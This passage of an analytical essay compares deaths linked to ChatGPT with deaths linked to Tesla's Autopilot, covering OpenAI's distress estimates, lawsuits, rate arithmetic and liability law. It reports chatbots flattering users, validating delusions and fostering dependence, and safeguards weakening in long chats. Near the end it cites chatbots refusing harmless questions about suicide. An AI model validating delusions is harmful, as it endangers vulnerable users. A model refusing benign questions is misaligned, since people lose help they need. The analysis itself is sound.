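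It is well documented that chatbots agree with users' delusions. Researchers at Stanford University tested how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts or psychosis and reported in 2025 that some replies made the crisis worse. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) argues that chatbots validate users' thoughts because companies design them to keep people engaged. It is a commentary by psychiatric writers based on reported incidents, which can be used to identify a danger but not to measure it. Neither publication shows how often a chatbot's agreement makes a worried person delusional. People who are becoming psychotic may seek out a listener who agrees, and before chatbots existed they found confirmation in television broadcasts and strangers' glances.

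OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT may give a crisis number when a user first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. This is the easiest of the alleged mechanisms to check in a single case, because a full transcript would show whether the replies to similar messages got worse over time. It would not show whether better replies would have saved the person.

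Emotional dependence is harder to attribute to the product. In a report on GPT-4o published eight months before Raine's death, OpenAI warned that users "might form social relationships with the AI" and need other people less. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, audited 59 language models and found that expressions of intimacy towards users rose rapidly in mid-2024, around the time GPT-4o and some of its competitors came out. The audit did not measure how this affected people. A controlled study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also among Tuquero's sources, suggested in March 2025 that ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users lonelier. But lonely people may also use it more, and findings about loneliness are weak evidence about suicide.

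Matthew Bergman, the lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, put the charge of dependence more strongly, saying that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to emotionally entangle users", according to Fortune (2025). He is alleging intent, and proving it will probably take internal documents, since evidence that users became attached would not be enough.

The last alleged mechanism is a failure to connect users with help. In the Raine case, the two sides disagree more about whether ChatGPT should have ended the conversation or alerted somebody than about whether it mentioned crisis services. In late 2025 OpenAI sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers and could notify the police if it saw an imminent risk. It did not report suicidal users to the police, citing their privacy. This was defensible, because a police visit can frighten or endanger somebody in a crisis, but it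 meant that nobody else learned of the plans some users had shared only with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's reviews of conversations about violence did not always lead to a warning either. Months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the company banned the shooter's account. Employees debated whether to tell the authorities, and managers decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. After the shooting, OpenAI changed its rules on when to contact the police about violence.

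Studies of many users could eventually show that one design leads to more suicides than another, but not that the design caused a particular death. To decide that, a court needs the person's history, the full transcript and some evidence of how the person responded to the chatbot, such as a change of plan after a reply. It must still judge what would have happened otherwise.

### OpenAI's estimate of users in distress

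In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate, based on an analysis of its own users' conversations, of how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had said that month that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so:

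800 million × 0.15% = about 1.2 million people

800 million × 0.07% = about 560,000 people

The estimate depends on how OpenAI defined these signs and how well it detected them. The percentages are so small that a slightly stricter or looser definition could change the result by hundreds of thousands of people. The same people may appear in more than one week, so multiplying 1.2 million by 52 would not give a yearly total.

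Reading the 1.2 million as people ChatGPT had harmed would be a bigger mistake, because the estimate measures distress among users. Somebody may open ChatGPT because of suicidal thoughts that began years ago, and the estimate would be the same whether the conversation then helped, did nothing or made things worse. In an argument about responsibility, it is mainly useful for showing how many vulnerable people OpenAI knew it was serving.

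Altman had sounded more confident two weeks before the estimate came out, writing on 14 October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would safely relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. In his January reply to Musk, he stressed how hard it was to protect vulnerable people without spoiling the product for everyone else. His January description fits the evidence better, since OpenAI had faced at least ten new lawsuits since his October statement and was still adding safeguards.

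OpenAI introduced some of those safeguards in September 2025, when it let parents link their accounts to their teenagers', set hours of use and receive a notification if ChatGPT detected signs of possible harm. It then began to introduce a system that predicts whether a user is under 18. In October it announced tests of how emotionally reliant users become on new models. A parental notification might have helped in a case like Raine's, but most of the nine people counted were adults.

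### People whom chatbots may have helped

A list of deaths linked to ChatGPT leaves out anyone who felt better after talking to it, just as a list of Autopilot deaths leaves out any crashes that Autopilot prevented. A Harvard Business Review analysis in April 2025 found that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI, and many people find a chatbot cheaper and easier to reach than a counsellor.

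Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a chatbot can help people in distress, which demand alone does not prove. In a randomised trial that Dartmouth College researchers reported in 2025, adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial is weak evidence about ChatGPT, however, because the researchers trained Therabot on material written for treatment and staff watched over the conversations. OpenAI built ChatGPT for general use, and nobody supervises its conversations in that way.

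OpenAI's 100 referrals in the Raine case illustrate the difficulty of counting deaths that ChatGPT may have prevented. If a referral led someone else to call a crisis line and survive, the case would almost never become public. Nobody has counted such cases, so they can't be subtracted from the deaths.

### Why there is no official count

When Musk shared the post, no federal rule required chatbot companies to report deaths the way NHTSA's Standing General Order requires carmakers to report crashes. Writers had to compile a total from lawsuits and news stories. Such a total misses deaths where the family never looked at the phone or chose to stay private. It also grows when lawyers and reporters take an interest, even if the number of deaths stays the same.

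A California law signed in October 2025 will produce some official figures. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures won't show how many people died, and a high number could mean either that many users are in distress or that the chatbot is good at detecting it.

A reporting rule for deaths linked to ChatGPT would also be harder to write than the one for cars. A Tesla's log can show whether Autopilot was on within 30 seconds of a crash. There is no similar window for a conversation, because it may have influenced someone months before their death or not at all. Regulators would have to decide whether to count everyone who had used ChatGPT before dying, a huge and nearly meaningless number, or only those who had discussed something related to their death.

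### The lawsuits since January 2026

The cases have become more varied since Musk's post. In June 2026 a mother sued over her daughter's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT's design had led to it (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their complaint does not involve emotional dependence or delusion.

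Other suits concern violence. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone. In October the widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company either. If these deaths are counted, "linked to ChatGPT" covers deaths involving suicide, medical advice, drug use and mass murder, and a single total shows very little about what went wrong.

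State governments have also taken legal action against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of the company by May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), and the state sued in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints. The states coordinated the complaints and share the same lawyers, so the suits are not the result of eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

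The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They give examples of the chatbot assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also complain about poor tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that act against their users' wishes. Their main claim depends largely on what OpenAI promised and knew. The states could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, much as California won its case over Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" without proving that the name had caused a crash.

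On the same day, Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, and its partners filed four more private suits in San Francisco. One is over the April 2026 death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The group expects all four to join the coordinated California cases, where the families will have to prove that ChatGPT's design contributed to the harm each person suffered. The states may not need to prove this in their own cases.

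## Whether the two kinds of death can be compared

In his reply to Musk, Altman mentioned the Autopilot deaths without spelling out what followed from them. A reader could take him to be making this argument:

1. More than 50 people have died in crashes related to Autopilot.
2. Nine deaths have been linked to ChatGPT.
3. Both numbers count deaths linked to a product.
4. Fifty is more than nine, so Autopilot is the more dangerous product.
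5. Musk's company makes Autopilot, so he is in no position to criticise ChatGPT.

Altman never stated the fourth step. TechRadar read him as implying the fifth, and his remark about accusations and confessions supports this. The fifth step doesn't logically depend on the fourth, since Musk could be badly placed to criticise ChatGPT even if Autopilot were the safer product. But Altman had little reason to give a number unless he expected readers to compare it with the nine.

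### What each number counts

The Autopilot count rests mainly on evidence that the system was on, and the ChatGPT count on claims by families, lawyers or reporters that the conversations did something. Applying the same rule to both products changes the numbers a great deal:

| Rule for including a death, as of January 2026 | Tesla's systems | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The person was using the product shortly before, whatever its role | 54 | Probably tens of thousands of suicides a year |
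| Somebody has publicly reported or alleged a link | 65 | 9, or at least 11 with newer cases |
| A regulator or court has found that the design appears to have contributed | At least 14, in the US alone | 0 |

ChatGPT has by far the higher number under the first rule, and Tesla's systems have the higher number under the other two. ChatGPT's zero needs some caution because no agency had the job of investigating chatbots, which made a finding unlikely. Federal investigators have been studying Autopilot crashes since 2016 and can demand Tesla's data.

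Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, rank sources of evidence about harm from AI and put vehicle crash filings in the top tier, as direct measurement. For chatbots and self-harm they had to use a database of news reports, and their results show how unstable such a count is. They searched for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two cases in 2024. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

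Nearly all of the increase must come from a few entries that each cover many conversations, not from chatbots becoming five thousand times more harmful in a year. Of the 12 entries, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite reports, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

### Deaths per user, per hour and per mile

Even perfect counts of both kinds of death would not show which product is more dangerous, because far more people use ChatGPT than Autopilot. OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That fits Altman's "almost a billion" a month earlier.

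Nobody publishes the number of people who use Autopilot. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives two figures that help. By the end of 2025 Tesla had delivered 8.9 million cars in its history and had 1.10 million active FSD subscriptions, a total that also includes customers who bought the package outright. The first figure is probably too high for a count of users, since owners have scrapped some of the cars and some drivers never turn the system on. The second leaves out everyone who uses only Autopilot. Taking the larger figure, which is kinder to Tesla:

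50 deaths ÷ 8.9 million cars = 5.6 deaths per million cars

9 deaths ÷ 900 million users = 0.01 deaths per million users

That makes Tesla's rate more than 500 times ChatGPT's. But the 50 deaths happened over about ten years, while the nine all appear to have happened in 2025. The critics' dataset of Autopilot deaths grew by 14 in the year to November 2025, although some may be older deaths that the compilers found late. With 14 deaths, Tesla's rate for one year is about 1.6 per million cars, still about 160 times ChatGPT's.

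A rate per hour requires more guesswork. Tesla customers drove 4.25 billion miles on FSD in 2025, according to Teslarati (2026). If they drove the same distance on Autopilot, and averaged 40 mph overall, they spent about 210 million hours with one of the systems on. If each ChatGPT user spends two hours a week on it, the total is about 94 billion hours a year. The table uses these assumptions. Its last column shows the result if ChatGPT had contributed to 3,000 deaths in the year, a number chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

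| Rate for one year | Tesla's systems, 14 deaths | ChatGPT, 9 deaths | ChatGPT, if the number were 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million cars or users | 1.6 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Per 100 million hours of use | 6.6 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| Per 100 million miles | 0.16 | No equivalent | No equivalent |

With nine deaths, ChatGPT looks far safer than Tesla's systems both per user and per hour. With 3,000, it would be about twice as deadly per user and half as deadly per hour. The ranking then depends on the measure because, on these assumptions, a ChatGPT user uses it for about 100 hours a year, while the average Tesla runs on Autopilot or FSD for 24.

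Which of these measures is useful depends on the decision. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager have an account might care about the risk per user. A driver deciding whether to switch on Autopilot will make the trip either way, so the useful comparison is with driving the same miles by hand.

Driving is also dangerous without automation. At the US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and at the same 40 mph, ordinary driving kills about 44 people per 100 million hours. Even a driver-assistance system that prevented most crashes would look deadly beside a chatbot, so the comparison in step 4 partly reflects the danger of driving itself. The gap between 44 and 6.6 is not good evidence that Tesla's systems are safer, because the critics' list is incomplete and the national average is a poor baseline.

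Both groups of users have kept growing. BNN Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and by December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD users at the end of September (刘, *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*, 2026). Both death counts would therefore probably rise even if neither product became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating the trend in use separately from the trend in harm, and not classifying a risk if either estimate is too uncertain. At present, following this advice would rule out a firm answer for ChatGPT.

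### Suicides that would happen without any chatbot

An estimated 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to the World Health Organization in WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. The global rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people, adjusted for age, as the International Association for Suicide Prevention noted in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). For a billion people:

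1 billion × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 89,000 deaths a year

These are the WHO's latest estimates, and they describe a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they make a reasonable baseline for a world without it. The baseline is rough because about 61 percent of the world's suicides happen in countries where the WHO has to model the rate for lack of good death records, and because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, income and country. The true baseline could be well above or below 89,000, but it is almost certainly in the tens of thousands.

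Altman himself made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and supposed that 10 percent of those people used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 a week. Fortune (2025) described them as people who may have talked to ChatGPT and then killed themselves anyway. That description goes further than the calculation, which would also count people who used ChatGPT for homework or recipes and never mentioned suicide to it.

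Given this baseline, a person's use of ChatGPT shortly before death is weak evidence that it caused the death. If a third of users open ChatGPT on any given day, about 30,000 people a year would die by suicide on a day when they had used it, even if it had no effect on anyone. The number would be higher if people in distress are more likely to turn to a chatbot. A lawyer for the Raine family told Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam Raine talked to before he died. Its alleged replies to him are much better evidence than the timing, because most people who use a chatbot before a suicide presumably do not receive encouragement from it.

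But a baseline this large could also hide a serious effect. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among a billion users by 1 percent, it would cause about 890 extra deaths a year, roughly a hundred times the number in the post Musk shared. Nobody would notice that in the global figures, since the rate changed by about the same proportion between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9. ChatGPT could equally be preventing 890 deaths a year unnoticed, and the nine known cases aren't enough to tell whether it raises or lowers the rate.

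### Why a crash is easier to explain

Investigators can often work out why a particular car crashed. A log records the speed, the pedals and whether Autopilot was on, and an engineer can calculate whether the car would have stopped if someone had braked two seconds earlier. Even when the answer is incomplete, the disagreement is about a few seconds of recorded events. In Katy, the data show that the accelerator was fully pressed but not why the driver pressed it, and Marquette University Law School called it an open question whether automation or negligent driving causes deaths like Martha Avila's.

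Unlike a car's log, a chatbot transcript contains much of what the person was thinking, but nobody can calculate what that person would have done after a different reply. Harm may also build up slowly. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on testing chatbots' safety, psychiatric researchers describe a minority of users who appear to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and write that risk "rarely appears at a single tipping point". An investigator may therefore find no single reply comparable to a missed stop sign.

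Clinicians' case reports have the same limit. They can suggest how a chatbot might strengthen a delusion, but they can't show that it did, because the illness might have developed in the same way without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description and not an established diagnosis.

### Studies that could measure a chatbot's effect

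*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group about themselves or someone close to them. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of them, and in about half of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide. ChatGPT featured in 68 percent of the accounts, which may only reflect its popularity.

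The support group collected these accounts from people who wanted to report harm, so the accounts can't show how common such harm is, and the researchers say they don't support conclusions about cause. Most of the harm with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But more people were also using chatbots, and the group only began collecting accounts in August, so it may have been more likely to hear about recent cases.

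Hospital records avoid some of this self-selection. Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several cases in which a chatbot appeared to have worsened delusions or other symptoms, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. This method finds only patients whose clinicians wrote about chatbots, and it doesn't show how many patients used one without harm or were helped by it.

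Several other designs could come closer to measuring an effect:

- **A prospective cohort study** follows users from before any crisis. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, propose recruiting high-risk teenagers and asking them several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to for support. The teenagers could also share their transcripts, so researchers could see whether thoughts got worse before or after particular conversations.
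- **A case-control study** compares people who died by suicide with similar people who did not, and asks whether their use of chatbots differed. It is faster, but families would have to provide transcripts, and suicidal people may use chatbots more for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot.
- **A natural experiment** uses a sudden change, such as an update or a long outage. If self-harm rose among users just after an update and not among similar people who did not use the product, the update would be a plausible cause.
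- **A randomised trial** gives a new safeguard to some users at random before others. This deals best with differences between users, and it is easier to defend ethically than giving anyone a chatbot that researchers expect to be worse.

Suicide is too rare for most trials to detect a change in deaths. At the global suicide rate, detecting a 10 percent reduction would take roughly 17 million people in each group for a year, assuming the usual statistical standards. Only a company as large as OpenAI could run such a trial, and it would also need a lawful way to learn which users had died. The WHO says more than 20 people may attempt suicide for each adult who dies by it. If so, a trial that counted attempts would need fewer than a million people in each group, and one that measured suicidal thoughts would need fewer still.

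As of August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues had found no prospective research on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk. Most studies test chatbots' replies to messages that researchers wrote, usually one message at a time. These tests can identify dangerous replies but can't show what happens to people who receive them.

### Control, supervision and bystanders

Autopilot moves the car, so if it steers into a barrier, the car will crash unless somebody intervenes. ChatGPT produces words, and a person has to act on them. This difference makes it easier to hold Tesla responsible for what its software does, though not necessarily for the whole crash. It does not excuse OpenAI, because people can bear responsibility for what they persuade someone else to do, especially someone they know is vulnerable.

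The user's role supports the opposite conclusion. A Tesla driver holds a licence, has agreed to supervise and can take over by braking or turning the wheel. OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, but its users aren't given the job of supervising it. Nobody has trained them to check a chatbot's effect on their own judgement, and the people in most danger may be unable to. In about 40 percent of accounts, Morrin and colleagues recorded a loss of insight, meaning that people no longer recognised that something was wrong with their thinking. Only a third of the accounts mentioned an earlier mental illness, so many of these people may have had no warning that they were at risk.

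This makes "the user should have known better" a much weaker defence for OpenAI than "the driver should have watched the road" is for Tesla. Comparing the user to a drunk driver, whom no carmaker is expected to save from every mistake, doesn't help OpenAI much either, because psychosis, unlike drinking, is not a choice.

Both products can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Martha Avila and Suzanne Adams were both at home, Avila when a Tesla hit her house and Adams when her son killed her. Bystanders probably make up a larger share of the Tesla deaths, because any fast-moving car endangers the people around it. Of the eight people identified in the ChatGPT count, only Adams was killed at home by someone else, and Morrin and colleagues found harm to others in five of their 185 accounts. But bystanders' share of the ChatGPT deaths could rise quickly if courts find that ChatGPT contributed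 to the mass shootings that have since led to lawsuits or criticism of OpenAI.

### What product-liability law treats alike

Families suing Tesla and families suing OpenAI both argue that the company chose a defective design, gave inadequate warnings and could have foreseen the misuse. Nobody disputes that product liability law applies to cars, but plaintiffs in a chatbot case first have to show that they are suing over a product and not over speech.

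Older rulings make it difficult to apply product-liability law to chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court ruled that product-liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. A chatbot's maker could argue that harmful replies are also ideas, so the law does not cover them either.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind the California judge who will handle the ChatGPT cases, but it may explain why plaintiffs there focus on features such as memory and flattery instead of individual sentences.

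If that approach succeeds, OpenAI will face much the same questions as Tesla did in Benavides, including whether a safer design was available and whether it would have prevented the death. The second question will usually be harder to answer for a chatbot. The Benavides jury could assign Tesla a third of the fault partly because it could consider what a camera or automatic braking might have done in the last few seconds before the crash, whereas a jury in a suicide case has to judge how a person would have responded to a different conversation.

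### A fair charge of hypocrisy

Musk has objected to this kind of count when it concerned Tesla. After Joshua Brown's death in 2016, Musk shared a complaint that 1.3 million people die in car accidents each year, yet one death on Autopilot led people to call driverless cars unsafe. Fortune (2016) reported that he also told one of its writers to "do the bloody math". Tesla later made a similar objection to a newspaper's accounts of fatal crashes, writing that anecdotes were no substitute for "rigorous analysis and billions of miles of data".

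Musk was right to ask for a rate, though the one available in 2016 was too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Autopilot had one known death in 130 million miles, compared with about one per 100 million for ordinary cars. A single death is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. But if a count without a rate is unfair to Autopilot, it is also unfair to ChatGPT, and Musk shared the count of nine deaths without mentioning that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

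Musk argued in 2022 that the people Autopilot saves never know it. According to Fortune, he added that the important thing was that the system was "very clearly safer than not deploying it". Altman could make the same argument about users who decided against suicide after talking to a chatbot. A study cited by Zuromski and colleagues offers a little evidence for this, since 3 percent of student users said an AI companion had stopped them from attempting suicide. Those students used a companion app and reported on themselves, so the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT prevents suicides, but Musk has offered little better evidence that Autopilot saves people without their knowing.

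The charge of hypocrisy is therefore fair, but it doesn't answer Musk's warning, because whether ChatGPT endangers people does not depend on who says so. Musk's record would matter if people had to take his word for it, and his ownership of a rival chatbot is a good reason to distrust his word. But he was repeating claims that anyone could check against lawsuits and news reports.

Futurism's *Going on the Record* complained that Altman almost dismissed the deaths as a consequence of ChatGPT's popularity. This is a bit harsh, since he called the cases tragic and accepted responsibility for trying to do better. But he did not address whether ChatGPT had contributed to any of them. He had come closer to doing so in the Carlson interview, where he said of users who had died, "Maybe we could have said something better."

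Altman also had better evidence available. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose the test and published the result itself, and fewer bad answers do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. But unlike Autopilot's safety record, this evidence concerns the danger Musk was warning about.

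### Products that people trust too much

Altman's comparison is much stronger as a claim about how Tesla and OpenAI behaved than as a claim about numbers. Each company released a product to a very large number of people, and it works well enough that users trust it more than they should. Both companies could have foreseen this, and both put much of the responsibility on users.

People who have found a chatbot helpful for months may develop something like automation complacency. Half of the people whose length of use Morrin and colleagues could establish had used a chatbot for at least a year. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which unsafe content increased as a conversation went on, so a chatbot's safeguards may weaken just as a user has come to rely on it.

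OpenAI has evidence of this reliance from its own users. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of them showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million of 900 million people. Some may just have enjoyed talking to it, and OpenAI warned that detecting such rare signs produces false alarms. But since OpenAI can make this estimate, it can hardly call over-reliance unforeseeable. Fortune reports that Matthew Bergman, the lawyer who accused OpenAI of entangling users on purpose, also alleges that it rushed GPT-4o out to dominate the market.

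On this version of the comparison, Altman's criticism of Tesla also applies to OpenAI. If Tesla should not have released Autopilot without better safeguards against misplaced trust, the same reasoning counts against OpenAI's release of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's best reply is that its safeguards burden other users more than Tesla's do. A stricter camera check annoys a driver who was already watching the road, but it doesn't make the car less useful. A chatbot that treats every mention of death as an emergency can fail people who need an answer. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots refused harmless questions such as "What is suicide?", and another study in which only 4 percent of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. This supports Altman's point that guardrails involve a trade-off. His point applies less to replies that validate a delusion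 or encourage someone to hide a crisis, because removing those would burden other users very little.
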